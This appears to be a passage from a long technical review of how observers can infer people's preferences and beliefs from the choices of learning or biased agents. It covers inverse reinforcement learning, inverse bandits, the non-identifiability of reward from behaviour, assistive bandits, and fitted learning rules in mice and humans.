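In the main example, two women walk through a small grid of streets. Alice takes the shortest route toward a vegetarian café but goes into a donut shop on the way. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the shop, and reaches the café. Another branch of the donut shop sells the same donuts closer to where they both started.

Suppose that a donut is worth 10 on arrival and −5 one step later, and the café is worth nothing on arrival and 12 one step later. The nearer donut shop is four steps away and the other is five, with the café two steps beyond it. If k = 1, the café is worth 12/9, or 1.33, at the start, and a donut from the nearer shop is worth 10/5 − 5/6, or 1.17. Both women therefore prefer the café. But at the door of the second shop, a donut is worth 7.5 and the café only 3. Alice is naive and doesn't foresee that she will prefer the donut there. Beth is sophisticated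 and knows that the short route would end in a donut, which is worth only 0.95 at the start. If a longer, eight-step route to the café avoids the shop, the café is still worth 1.2 at the start, so she takes that route.

An observer who knows what donuts are worth to Alice can use her walk to infer how much she values the café. Because she ignored the nearer donut shop, the café's later benefit must be more than 10.5, and because she gave in at the second one, it must be less than 30. Anywhere in that range, the café is worth more to her in total than the donut she ate, which is worth only 5. The range depends on how impulsive the observer thinks she is.

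| Assumed k | Least the café could be worth | Most the café could be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 16.7 |
| 1 | 10.5 | 30 |
| 2 | 11.2 | 58.3 |

She prefers the café to the donut in every row, so the order of her preferences does not depend on k. The strength of her preference does depend on k, and its upper limit keeps rising as k increases, because someone impulsive enough would pass up almost any later benefit. With no discounting, no value fits, and the observer has to attribute her walk to chance or look for another cause.

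Evans and colleagues treat all five items as unknown. They give each one a uniform prior over a limited range, calculate how probable the observed route is for every combination on a grid of values, and apply Bayes' rule:

P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) P(θ).

This leaves two main explanations for Alice's route. Either her choices are very noisy, or she is naive and prefers the café to donuts, but not by enough to resist the donuts.

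### The closed noodle shop

Beth's detour has another explanation if she might not know the town well. Her route passes a closed noodle shop. She may have set out for noodles, not knowing the shop was closed, and settled for the café.

To interpret the detour, the observer needs a view of what she believed. Suppose that she either thinks the shop is open or knows it is closed, that her favourite is either noodles or the café, and that all four combinations are equally likely at first. She takes this route 90% of the time if she wants noodles and thinks the shop is open, and 10% of the time otherwise. After seeing the detour, the observer should put the probability of that combination at 75%, and the probability that noodles are her favourite at 83%. If the observer then learns that she had read a notice about the closure, the probability that noodles are her favourite drops back to 50%. Evans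 and colleagues find the same pattern in their model: the route is evidence that she strongly likes noodles if she was confident that the shop was open, and is uninformative about noodles if she wasn't.

An observer can therefore learn about her tastes from evidence that has nothing to do with food, such as which notices she has read.

In another example, the same person eats donuts on two trips and takes Beth's detour to the café on a third. An observer who assumed noisy but consistent planning would infer that she prefers donuts and would have to treat the detour as a random error. The model of Evans and colleagues slightly favours the café, with a probability of 0.59, because someone who goes out of her way to avoid temptation probably doesn't want to give in to it. This probability rises if the observer starts out thinking very noisy behaviour is less likely.

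### Comparing the model with human judges

The walkers are imaginary, so they have no true preferences to check the model against. Evans and colleagues instead compared the model's inferences with human judgments, assuming that people are good at working out one another's preferences in simple, familiar situations.

In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's or Beth's walk. They knew the walker had accurate information about the restaurants, and they had seen two earlier trips that suggested she preferred the café. They rated four explanations on a scale from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth, above explanations such as wanting variety.

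The second experiment didn't show people any earlier trips or tell them that the walker was well informed. Thirty-one people explained Alice's walk in their own words, and 40 explained a version of Beth's walk in which the noodle shop was closed. The researchers sorted the answers into categories and compared them with the model's results. The three leading explanations for each walk were the same in both, with false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation. Evans and colleagues point out that temptation explains these walks only if the café's value lies in a fairly narrow range, so it is a less likely explanation when nothing else is known about the walker.

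In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three trips with two donut meals, and 27 of them (54%) inferred a preference for the café. Evans and colleagues report a margin of error of 7 percentage points. If each person gave one answer, the usual margin would be about 14 points, so the result doesn't show that most people would infer this preference. It does suggest that many people consider more than how often someone chose each option, since counting choices would have led nearly everyone to say donuts.

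These experiments are better evidence of how people explain behaviour than of whether those explanations are right. People and the model could make the same mistake, and Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority.

### Planners who look only a short way ahead

Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, describes a follow-up called *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents*. Evans and co-workers added procrastinators, planners who judge their options by running random simulations, and "greedy" or "myopic" planners, who give too little thought to the future. They found everyday situations in which an observer who assumes optimal planning makes mistakes that can become arbitrarily large.

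Short-sightedness matters especially for learners because exploring gives up some reward now for the chance of more later. Suppose a Thai restaurant opens, and the newcomer thinks there is a 30% chance that dinners there are worth 1 to her and a 70% chance that they are worth 0.4. The noodle bar reliably gives her 0.6. A first Thai dinner is worth 0.58 on average, so she will stay with noodles if she thinks only about tonight. If she planned for ten evenings and one visit would tell her which value was right, she would try the Thai restaurant, because she could go back if it was good and return to noodles if it wasn't. That plan is worth 7.06 in total on average, compared with 6 for noodles every night.

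An observer who knows her beliefs but wrongly assumes she is planning for ten evenings can explain her refusal only by her tastes. The observer will infer that even the good version of the Thai restaurant would be worth less than 0.65 to her, when it would in fact be worth 1. She may never try the restaurant, and an observer who uses this inference to advise her will never suggest it.

### Reading a learner's estimates from her choice probabilities

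Petriconi and colleagues infer less about the agent than Evans and colleagues do. They assume that the learner wants reward and has no planning biases, and they try to recover only how much better she thinks one option is than another. They give two reasons for aiming at her estimates rather than the true averages. Her estimates drive her choices, and without further information, they are all that her choices can reveal about rewards. The true averages are also harder to recover, because a good learner rarely tries the worse options. Even mistaken estimates may help a second learner who starts from them and improves on them.

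Their inversion formula uses the newcomer's choice probabilities and her uncertainty about each option. Suppose her uncertainty is 0.5 for both restaurants, and she goes to the noodle bar with probability 0.8 and the grill with probability 0.2. On the normal curve, these probabilities correspond to points 0.84 standard deviations above and below the mean, so the estimated gap between the restaurants is 0.5 × 0.84 + 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.84.

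A small error in the probabilities matters little here. If the observer misreads 0.8 as 0.809, the gap changes by 0.03. The same error at 0.99 is much more serious: reading it as 0.999 increases the gap by 0.76, and reading it as 0.981 reduces it by 0.25. Petriconi and colleagues prove that if every estimated probability is within η of the truth, the error in the gap is at most

(σ(N) + σ(G)) × c × η,

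where σ(N) and σ(G) are her uncertainties about the two restaurants, and c is the steepest slope of the inverse curve over the range of probabilities the observer uses. On the normal curve, this slope is 3.6 at a probability of 0.8 and 37.5 at 0.99.

The formula also shows that misreading a probability matters less as the learner becomes more certain, because the error is multiplied by the learner's uncertainties. This is partly why the bound on the average error over a record of T rounds falls roughly like 1/√T. The bound also falls because rounds too one-sided to use count as having no error.

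If the observer estimates the probabilities by counting choices in B batches of n, each with a fixed policy, then with K options and a confidence level of 1 − δ the largest counting error is at most

η = √(ln(2KB/δ) / (2n)).

For four options, 20,000 rounds and 95% confidence, η is 0.09 with batches of 500 and 0.04 with batches of 2,000. The guarantee covers only options she picks with probability greater than 2η, so with batches of 500 it doesn't cover any option she picks less than about 19% of the time.

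Petriconi and colleagues also tried estimating the probabilities from the learner's previous 20, 50 or 100 choices while her policy kept changing, which is closer to watching a person. As the learners settled, the estimates generally became more accurate, but the share of usable rounds shrank. They have no guarantee for this version.

A wrong model of the learner can affect the inference in two ways. If she forms her beliefs as the observer assumes but turns them into choices slightly differently, for instance by Thompson sampling, the effect is like misreading the probabilities. If she forms her beliefs differently, for instance by remembering only her last few dinners, the difference adds directly to the error, and a longer record does not reduce it.

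### Twenty-five years of liver transplants

Laboratory examples don't establish whether anyone can infer beliefs from real-world records. In *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, Alihan Hüyük, Daniel Jarrett and Mihaela van der Schaar studied how American doctors matched donated livers with patients between 1995 and 2020. When an organ arrived, the doctors chose among the patients who were waiting. The researchers described each possible match by eight features, including age, weight difference and several blood tests, and assumed that a match's value is a weighted sum of these features. The doctors don't know the right weights and revise their beliefs about them over the years.

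The researchers developed two methods. The first assumes that the decision-maker updates beliefs by Bayes' rule after seeing how well each decision turned out. The observer can't see how the decision-maker judged those outcomes, so the method alternates between drawing plausible judged outcomes, given its current guess at the true weights and starting beliefs, and using them to improve that guess. The second method assumes only that the beliefs change gradually. It is more flexible but gives no information about the true weights.

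The researchers applied the second method to the transplant record. Two blood tests, creatinine and INR (a measure of how slowly blood clots), had the least influence on decisions in 2000. They became much more important in the following years, less important towards the end of the decade, and more important again from 2015. These changes match the history of transplant policy, although the method had no information about it. In 2002 the United States introduced a score for the severity of liver disease that gives these two tests the most weight. Doctors then made growing use of exceptions to the score, and a cap on exceptions followed in 2015. A third test in the score, bilirubin, gained importance only from 2008. The researchers suggest possible reasons for this but have no firm explanation.

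The accuracy test used data on real patients and organs, with simulated decision-makers. The table gives the average error in the inferred beliefs, summed over the eight weights.

| Simulated decision-maker | Assuming equal weights | Assuming fixed beliefs | Assuming Bayesian learning | Assuming gradual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the true weights from the start | 0.477 | 0.252 | 0.120 | 0.201 |
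| Learns by Thompson sampling | 0.395 | 0.206 | 0.140 | 0.178 |
| Learns everything at one moment | 0.238 | 0.262 | 0.234 | 0.150 |
| Learns, then partly forgets | 0.238 | 0.154 | 0.147 | 0.140 |

Each method did best on the learners that suited its assumptions. The advantage is clear for the decision-maker who learns everything at once, but small for the one who forgets. The first row is odd, because fixed beliefs are the correct assumption there. Results for the method that assumes fixed beliefs varied widely across the five runs, so it may have failed in one or two of them.

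The simulations also tested methods that recover only the true weights. The inversion by Jacq and colleagues did about as well as assuming fixed beliefs. T-REX, which ranked decisions by date, had errors of 1.4 to 1.5, about three times the errors from assuming equal weights. It attributes any change over time to better decisions, but later patients may simply be sicker.

Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar say that their method describes the weights doctors acted as if they believed in, and does not identify anyone's real intentions. When INR became more important, doctors may have learned that it predicts who benefits from a transplant, or they may have been following a new rule they disagreed with. The inferred weights would be the same either way. They would also be the same if the growing use of exceptions reflected a change in priorities rather than in knowledge.

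### Why behaviour alone cannot separate the two

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that this difficulty is general. They define the *planner*, p, as everything that turns a reward function R into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner includes all the agent's skills, mistakes and biases. The observer sees only π and has to infer both p and R from it.

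Any reward function can explain an agent's behavior if it is paired with a suitable planner. Suppose the newcomer eats noodles every evening. She may love noodles and choose what she loves, hate them and reliably choose what she hates, or not care what she eats and choose noodles out of habit. Each explanation fits perfectly, and watching her in other towns need not help, because the observer can extend each planner to fit whatever she does there.

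The Boltzmann formula contains an exact example. Since exp(αU) = exp((−α)(−U)), a woman with α = 5 who prefers noodles by 0.2 behaves exactly like one with α = −5 who prefers the grill by 0.2. Evans and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by allowing only non-negative values of α. That is a reasonable assumption about people, but the observer didn't learn it by watching them.

Beliefs and preferences can trade off in the same way. If the newcomer's walk to the noodle bar shows that she expects the trip to be worth 6 to her on average, she may think there is a 60% chance that the bar is open and value the meal at 10, or think there is a 6% chance and value it at 100. The priors that Evans and colleagues chose cover limited ranges, which restricts how extreme these combinations can be.

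When theories fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any account that fits her behaviour must contain enough information to generate it, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program that generates it. The account in which she cares about nothing is that program with a zero reward attached, so it is about as simple as an account can be. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward adds almost nothing to the length, so the true account and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

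These results hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account is more complex than the empty ones, because a full account of someone's biases would have to specify details such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Even if the conjecture is false, choosing the simplest account still wouldn't distinguish the true preferences from their opposite.

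The practical stakes could be high. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier theorem about an observer who acts on the agent's behalf without any knowledge of its reward. Whatever the observer does, some reward function makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

### Adding assumptions, or asking better questions

Armstrong and Mindermann do not think the problem is hopeless, because people constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and these judgements often agree. People must therefore share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and do not come from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and suggest looking for the smallest set that would be enough to infer a person's preferences.

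The model of Evans and colleagues uses one such set of assumptions. It assumes that people try to get what they want and fail only through noise, false beliefs or impatience. The human judges explained Alice's and Beth's choices in much the same terms, which suggests that these assumptions are widely shared. An observer who makes them may be able to infer some things reliably but not others. Alice, for example, preferred the café at every rate of impatience in the table, but the strength of her preference depended on the rate.

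Asking people about their own biases is a limited solution. Armstrong and Mindermann point to evidence that people's views of their own values change with the order of the questions, and that people overlook many of their biases.

Asking different kinds of questions may help with false beliefs. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) study people who choose between short sequences of events, such as two clips of a robot looking for treasure. The robot takes one step to the left in the first clip and two in the second. Someone who wrongly believes that the left edge of the map wraps around to the right may prefer the first clip because she thinks it brings the robot closer to the treasure. An observer who assumes she knows the map would infer that she likes to see the robot on the left.

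Marklund and Van Roy give each clip the score

r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) + V(s_T),

where the r terms are the rewards within the clip and V is how well she expects things to go from its final state. Her false belief affects V but not r. The two can be separated because V cancels when both clips end in the same state. Suppose the newcomer wrongly believes that every dinner at the grill earns her a voucher. Her visits would make her look fonder of the grill than she is. But if she chooses between a grill dinner and a noodle dinner that both leave her with a voucher, only the food can make the difference.

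They prove that if r and V match all of a person's choices between clips, then r correctly ranks long-run futures by her preferences, even if her beliefs are wrong. The proof assumes that a reward function can represent her preferences, and that she chooses between clips as she would between the futures she imagines following them. It also assumes that where a clip ends doesn't affect how she imagines the very long run.

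The second assumption is normative because it rules out someone who reliably picks the clip she likes less. The theorem therefore doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, but it does keep the observer from mistaking false beliefs for tastes. However, the observer has to be able to ask the questions, because a record of where the newcomer ate will rarely contain two evenings that differ only in the food.

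## Whether a learner reveals more than an expert, and what a wrong learning model costs

Guo and colleagues treat exploration as the best evidence of how much worse the rejected options are, while Kong and colleagues discard it and use only the later choices. Choosing between these approaches requires knowing how much a learner's choices reveal compared with an expert's, and how much a wrong model of her learning would harm the inference. Giles and Chan studied both questions in simulations. They measured the information an observer gains as *mutual information*, the average reduction in uncertainty about the reward function. One bit is the information needed to decide between two equally likely answers.

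### Apples, bananas and a change of choice

Their simplest example has two actions, which we can picture as buttons on a vending machine. Button A gives an apple with probability 1 − ε and a banana with probability ε, and button B does the reverse. The observer knows that a woman likes one fruit and dislikes the other, but not which, and sees her press a button twice and get a fruit each time.

Suppose the fruit she likes is worth 1, the other is worth −1, and β = 1. If she is an expert who knows the odds and likes apples, she values A more than B by 2(1 − 2ε). With ε = 0.1, she presses A 83% of the time, and her two presses give the observer about 0.55 bits of information about which fruit she likes. With ε = 0.4, she presses A only 60% of the time, and the information falls to 0.06 bits. At ε = 0.5, the buttons are equally good, and her presses reveal nothing about which fruit she likes.

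A learner who knows nothing about the machine presses at random the first time, which also reveals nothing. Suppose she gets an apple and estimates the button's value from that one result. She presses the same button again 73% of the time if she likes apples and 27% of the time if she doesn't. Her second press therefore gives 0.16 bits of information about whether she likes apples, whatever ε is. This is less than the expert reveals at ε = 0.1 and more than the expert reveals at ε = 0.4.

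At ε = 0.5 the observer benefits from the learner's mistake. Pressing the same button again won't bring more of the same fruit, and if the learner knew that, she would have no reason to repeat or change her choice. After enough presses she would find out and then reveal as little as the expert. The observer also has to see which fruit came out, whereas most of the methods described so far use only the newcomer's choice of restaurant, not what she was served.

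### A case in which an expert reveals nothing

Giles and Chan then built an environment with four states and three actions in which no expert could reveal the reward. They took an arbitrary reward function and shaped it in three ways, which gave four candidates with the same Boltzmann policy. Watching an expert therefore leaves each candidate at its initial 25% probability. When the observer watched 500 attempts by a learner with β = 5, the probability of the true reward rose to almost 100%.

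This result is consistent with Jacq and colleagues' proof that shaping leaves every soft policy improvement unchanged, because their learner correctly evaluates every action before changing her policy. The learner here starts with an estimate of zero for every action and revises an estimate only after trying that action.

Suppose the noodle bar is worth 0.8 and the grill 0.6, and that β = 5. After one dinner at the grill, the newcomer values the grill at 0.6 and the noodle bar still at 0, so she goes back to the grill with probability 95%. Subtracting 1 from both rewards, a simple case of shaping, makes her first dinner at the grill worth −0.4, and she then goes back with probability 12%. An expert would behave the same way in both cases.

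But the observer has to know where her estimates started. A woman who expects 1 from every restaurant and gets 0.8 and 0.6 behaves exactly like one who expects 0 and gets −0.2 and −0.4. An observer who is wrong about her initial expectations will be wrong about the rewards by the same amount.

### Grid worlds and random environments

In a more natural test, simulated agents crossed a 5-by-5 grid with a hole and two reward squares. Each reward square was worth 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, so there were 25 possible reward functions. Each move had probability ε of going sideways instead of in the chosen direction. On average across three values of ε, a learner using Q-learning was more informative than an expert when β was 2, but the expert was more informative when β was 10. As ε increased, the expert became less informative and the Q-learner became more informative. Giles and Chan suspect that slipping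 slowed the Q-learner's progress, so its behaviour kept changing for longer.

They also generated random environments with three to six states and ran 200 attempts in each. In every case the Q-learner revealed more in total than the expert, usually within the first 30 attempts, although any single attempt revealed less. The expert's behaviour repeatedly showed how to act nearly optimally, while the learner's changes of behaviour showed how she had reacted to many different routes, including bad ones. A higher β made single attempts more informative but generally reduced the total, because a careful agent spends little time on anything but the best route.

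In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019), an expert revealed more than a learner when the observer saw only five choices among four options. Five choices by a nearly perfect expert raised the probability density of the true rewards by a factor of about 4.7, compared with 2.6 for the most informative learner. This doesn't conflict with the results for 200 attempts, because a learner has hardly begun to learn after five choices. An expert seems preferable for a short record, and a learner for a long one if the expert would keep repeating the same behaviour. All these comparisons assume that the observer knows exactly how the learner learns.

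### Mistaking a learner for an expert

Without that knowledge, the advantage can disappear. Using the same grid, where each of the 25 rewards starts with a probability of 4%, Giles and Chan had the observer treat a Q-learner with β = 2 as a settled expert. After 181 attempts, the probability of the true reward was barely above 4%. Treating an expert as a learner was about as bad.

The learner's earliest attempts did the most harm to reward inference. A learner wanders at first because she doesn't know where the rewards are, and an observer who mistakes her for an expert attributes the wandering to her preferences. The observer's inferences improve as she learns and her behaviour comes to match that of an expert. An observer who mistakes an expert for a learner also does better later on, because by then the observer expects competent behaviour.

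Assuming the wrong value for λ, a parameter of the learning rule, did much less damage. This parameter sets how far the learner relies on the rewards that followed an action (λ = 1) or on her own estimate of the next state (λ = 0). When the true value was 0.5, the observer gave the true reward a probability of at least 20% for any assumed value from 0 to 0.8. Only the most extreme mismatches were as harmful as treating the learner as settled. The methods of Jacq and of Ramponi also handled several learners that violated the methods' assumptions. In all these tests, though, the learner was a standard algorithm, and real people and animals may differ from the observer's model in ways that do more harm to the inference.

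### Whether to let people practise first

Researchers who collect demonstrations often let people practise before recording them. Giles and Chan think their results justify this, since practice keeps the most misleading attempts out of the recordings. It also means the observer doesn't need a model of learning. Recording for longer is a poor substitute, because the misleading attempts stay in the evidence, and 181 attempts were not enough to outweigh them.

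But practice also removes the evidence that only a learner can give, such as her reactions to bad routes, and it doesn't guarantee that she will end up behaving like an expert. Giles and Chan note that their own learners may never reach the expert's policy if they explore too little. It is probably best to record the practice but keep it separate from the later behaviour. An observer without a tested model of learning can then rely on the later behaviour alone, and one with such a model can check whether both imply the same reward.

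### Helping someone who is still learning

Chan and colleagues asked what an observer can do with such inferences. In their *assistive bandit*, a person asks for an option, a helper decides which option she gets, and she then sees the reward. The helper sees only which options she asked for and got. For example, the newcomer might name a restaurant every evening and a friend books a table, sometimes at a different one.

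Helping is easy if she already knows her tastes. Suppose she asks for the noodle bar 80% of the time and the grill 20%, and the noodle bar is better by 0.2. A friend who always books the place she has asked for most often will lose her at most

0.2 / (√0.8 − √0.2)² = 1

in total, however many years this goes on. No friend can promise this for a learner. Even someone who sees all the rewards must accept a regret that keeps growing, at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, for some possible rewards.

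The average loss can still go to zero if she asks most often for the restaurant with the best average so far. The friend must also keep booking every restaurant, though less and less often, and otherwise book the one she requests most. The repeat visits correct her averages, so her requests come to show which restaurant is best. Without these visits, she may ask for the grill after an unlucky dinner at the noodle bar, the friend will book the grill, and neither of them will try the noodle bar again, even if it is the better restaurant. Chan and colleagues prove that this can happen when a greedy learner has a friend who follows her most frequent request.

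### Why better learners can be harder to help

A very simple learner is easy to help. Under *win-stay, lose-shift*, she goes back to a restaurant after a good dinner and switches after a bad one. If dinners are good 80% of the time at the noodle bar and 60% at the grill, in the long run she eats at the grill one evening in three and gets about 0.07 fewer good dinners per evening than if she always ate at the noodle bar. But the friend can infer from each request whether last night's dinner was good, and can therefore keep a full record of the rewards and follow the best exploration strategy. Chan and colleagues prove that the learner and friend together can do as well as anyone who sees the rewards directly.

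A woman who averages all her past dinners does better alone, but one bad dinner in a hundred hardly affects what she asks for, so her requests reveal less about each reward. Chan and colleagues also prove that, in general, if the helper chooses the wrong one of N options with probability at most f, the person's requests must contain at least (1 − f) log₂ N − 1 bits of information about which is best. With four options and a 10% error rate, that is 0.8 bits.

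The experiment used four options and 50 rounds, with a neural network trained as the helper for each kind of learner. In the table below, the first two columns of figures are for an observer who only watches. They give the factor by which seeing five choices changed the probability density of the true rewards, and a factor below 1 is worse than having no evidence. The last two columns give the change in the number of rewards over 50 rounds when the helper steps in.

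| Learner | Evidence, right model | Evidence, treated as expert | Gain from help, right model | Gain from help, treated as expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best average so far, with 10% random choices | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −4.0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.6 | 1.1 | 3.8 | −2.0 |
| Thompson sampling | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Upper credible limit, a model of human choice | 1.0 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Gittins index, close to optimal | 2.6 | 1.2 | −0.7 | −1.5 |

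The win-stay, lose-shift learner had a regret of 3.5 with help, close to the 3.2 of the best learner working alone. Across 12 learners, those whose first five choices revealed more about the best option had less regret with a helper (a correlation of −0.82). The Gittins learner's choices were also informative, but it could hardly improve, and imperfect training made its helper slightly harmful.

A helper with the wrong learning model was often worse than no helper. The learner in the first row gained only from the helper trained for her, and lost up to 2.2 rewards with helpers trained for other learners. For instance, a helper that assumes win-stay, lose-shift will treat one of her random choices as evidence of a bad dinner. But the helper trained for her also improved the results of the other three imperfect learners. So although a wrong λ had only a mild effect in the grid world, some wrong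 learning rules do more harm, and the safest rule to assume may not be the one that describes the best learner.

Win-stay, lose-shift is also less appealing if the helper can't overrule a request, because every informative request then uses up a dinner. When the helper had to choose each round between acting and letting the person act, it learned to try the options for her first, then watch what she chose, and finally take over.

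### How mice respond to errors

These results make it important to know how real agents learn. In *Inferring learning rules from animal decision-making*, Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2020) studied 13 mice over 6,000 trials each. A pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and a mouse got water if it turned a wheel to report the correct side. The researchers described each mouse's policy by two weights, its sensitivity to the pattern and its bias towards a side. They then split every change in the weights into learning and random drift.

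They began with REINFORCE, the gradient method that Sivakumar and colleagues assume. On average, it accounted for 30% of the change in the mice's weights. The share rose to 92% when each weight k had its own learning rate αₖ and its own constant bₖ, called a baseline:

Δwₖ = αₖ (r − bₖ) gₖ.

Here r is 1 after a correct choice and 0 after an error, and g is the direction that makes the choice just made more likely. The share was only 53% in a simulation where the learner followed REINFORCE, so it is not a direct test of the rule. A standard comparison that penalizes extra parameters also favoured the rule with baselines for more of the mice than any other rule, though the best rule varied between animals. Nineteen rats that learned to compare two tones gave similar results.

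Many of the baselines were below 0 or above 1, so some updates made the mice worse at the task. If b = −0.2, a correct choice counts as 1.2 and an error as 0.2, so the mouse becomes more likely to repeat either one. An observer who used plain REINFORCE to infer the reward would conclude that errors carry a small positive reward.

The mice also adjusted their bias faster than their sensitivity to the pattern. LOGEL, the method of Ramponi and colleagues, lets the learning rate change from step to step but applies the same rate to every parameter. An observer using it could therefore mistake a quick adjustment of the bias for a strong preference. The observer could add baselines and separate rates to these methods, but each addition creates another way to explain a change without referring to the reward.

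In *Flexible inference for animal learning rules using neural networks*, Liu, Geadah and Pillow (2025) used a neural network to infer the learning rule from the same laboratory's mouse data. They trained it on some mice and tested it on others. A version with memory of earlier trials predicted choices better than REINFORCE, but improved the total log-likelihood by only about 1%. The inferred rule, too, included updates after errors that lowered accuracy, and predictions became clearly worse when the researchers ruled such updates out. It also included larger updates after a run of rewards, which a rule that uses only the current trial can't reproduce.

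However, Liu and colleagues point out that choices alone are not enough to determine the learning rule. Networks with different random starting points predicted the mice's choices about equally well but learned somewhat different rules. The odd updates after errors might come from forgetting, a habit of repeating choices, or a wrong model of how the mice turn weights into choices. The researchers knew that the mice got water for correct answers. An observer who also had to infer the reward would have even more explanations to choose from.

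### Habits and short memories in people

People, too, can seem to learn from rewards while partly doing something else. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven data sets with 594 participants. In most of the data sets, people learned which of three keys was correct for each of two to six pictures. For each mistake, Collins checked whether the person had previously pressed that wrong key more often than the other wrong key.

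People avoided their earlier mistakes when a block had few pictures, but appeared to ignore them when it had six, in four of the five data sets that included blocks this large. The best-fitting model combined a fast but limited working memory with a slow habit that strengthens the link between a picture and a key every time the person presses that key for the picture, whether the answer is right or wrong. The same combination fitted best in a version of the task where feedback was partly random.

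In a simulated bandit, habit alone did no better than chance, but habit combined with working memory produced behaviour much like that of a learner who estimates values. Memory leads the learner to choose the better option slightly more often, and habit then reinforces whichever option is chosen most. If the newcomer learns this way, an observer who applies the Boltzmann formula to her choices will overestimate how much she prefers noodles, even after she has settled. An observer who wants only to identify her favourite restaurant is less likely to be wrong, provided that memory steers her to it.

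An observer's model can include a tendency to repeat choices. In *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, researchers simulated learners with this tendency and recovered it along with the other parameters. True and estimated values correlated at 0.75 to 0.98. But in that test the model was correct, and the researchers knew the rewards.

The usual models also miss much of what people do in bandit problems. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, collected 617,871 choices by 862 people among four options whose payoffs drifted over time. The best conventional model, which kept one running value for each option and allowed for people's tendency to repeat choices, predicted 60.6% of the choices of people whose data had not been used to fit it. A flexible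 recurrent neural network predicted 68.3%, and guessing at random would predict 25%.

Eckstein and colleagues then kept the structure of the conventional model but let neural networks learn any rule for updating its values. This raised the figure only to 60.8%, so a better formula for revising a single value would not close the gap. People seem to remember more about past rewards than one number per option.

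*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (2026) gives a possible account of learning in a task with the same design. In its model, the latest reward from an option completely replaces that option's old value, while the values of the other options drift towards the recent average reward. A good dinner at the noodle bar would therefore also improve the newcomer's opinion of the grill.

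This would undermine the methods that use the end of exploration. Guo and colleagues can infer a gap from 200 visits because the learner's average becomes more precise with every visit. A woman who remembers only her last dinner at each restaurant knows no more after 200 visits than after one, and may keep switching even if the gap is large. The method of Petriconi and colleagues has a similar problem because it calculates her uncertainty from the number of visits. But the payoffs in these experiments kept changing, so old rewards were poor predictors of current ones. People may average over more of the past when payoffs are stable.

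Bidders in the laboratory reduced their regret over a session, though no one knew which rule they followed. This supports assuming only that people end up choosing fairly well, but with that assumption we can infer less about how strong their preferences are.

### Strong preferences or fast learning

Even an observer who has the right learning rule may confuse how much someone cares about a reward with how fast she learns from it. In the basic model of *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits*, the value of an option after n rounds is

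x(n) = Σ αρ(1 − α)ⁿ⁻ᵗ u(t),

where the sum runs over the rounds t up to n. Here u(t) is 1 if the person chose the option in round t and got a reward, and 0 otherwise. The learning rate is α, and ρ is her sensitivity to reward. She chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(x).

The first reward adds αρ to the value, so it reveals only the product. A woman with α = 0.1 and ρ = 5 and another with α = 0.5 and ρ = 1 both reach a value of 0.5 after one good dinner at the noodle bar. If the grill's value is 0, both go back with probability 62%. After ten good dinners, the first woman's value is 3.3 and the second's is 1.0, so they go back with probabilities of 96% and 73%. Their early choices would look much the same, and an observer would need the later ones to discover that the first woman cares five times as much. To infer both α and ρ, the observer needs choices from the learning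 period and the settled period.

In *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning*, Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues (2013) tried to separate reward sensitivity from learning rate in 392 sessions with 313 people. Participants judged whether a cartoon face had a long or a short mouth, and correct answers earned rewards more often for one length than for the other. Anhedonia, a reduced ability to feel pleasure, went with lower reward sensitivity but not with a lower learning rate. However, the two estimates were correlated at −0.41 across sessions, at least partly because a higher value of one can make up for a lower value of the other. Huys and colleagues found no strong evidence that either parameter differed between whole groups, such as people with and without depression.

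*Reinforcement Learning Disruptions in Individuals With Depression and Sensitivity to Symptom Change* (2021) reports the opposite pattern. Among people with depression, those with more anhedonia had lower learning rates and higher sensitivity to outcomes. The association disappeared when the analysis included people without depression. Differences between the patients or tasks may explain the conflict, but so could opposite errors in the two estimates.

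Whether researchers can estimate both a person's learning rate and the noise in their choices depends heavily on the design of the task. In *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans* (2022), the same action always led to the same outcome, and this linked the two quantities too closely to estimate both. The researchers set the learning rate to 0.06 for everyone and checked their results with other values. In *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* (2025), simulations recovered both quantities well unless choices were almost random.

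Exploration can also look like noise in a fitted model. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) fitted a Boltzmann-type model to an algorithm that picks a random option in a fixed share of rounds. The estimate of β fell as this share rose, although the algorithm had not necessarily become worse at telling good options from bad.

The researchers in all these studies knew which choices had earned a reward. An observer who doesn't know this also can't tell larger rewards from a higher ρ. LOGEL leaves the same ambiguity of scale.

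## When an agent stops trying an option that is better

Many methods for inferring rewards rely on the choices a learner makes once she has settled, which is reasonable if learners settle on what suits them best. But the newcomer can learn about a restaurant only by eating there, so a few unlucky meals early on may lead her to stop trying the better one. Her exploration has then *stalled*, and her routine looks the same as that of someone who has compared both restaurants thoroughly.

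### One bad dinner

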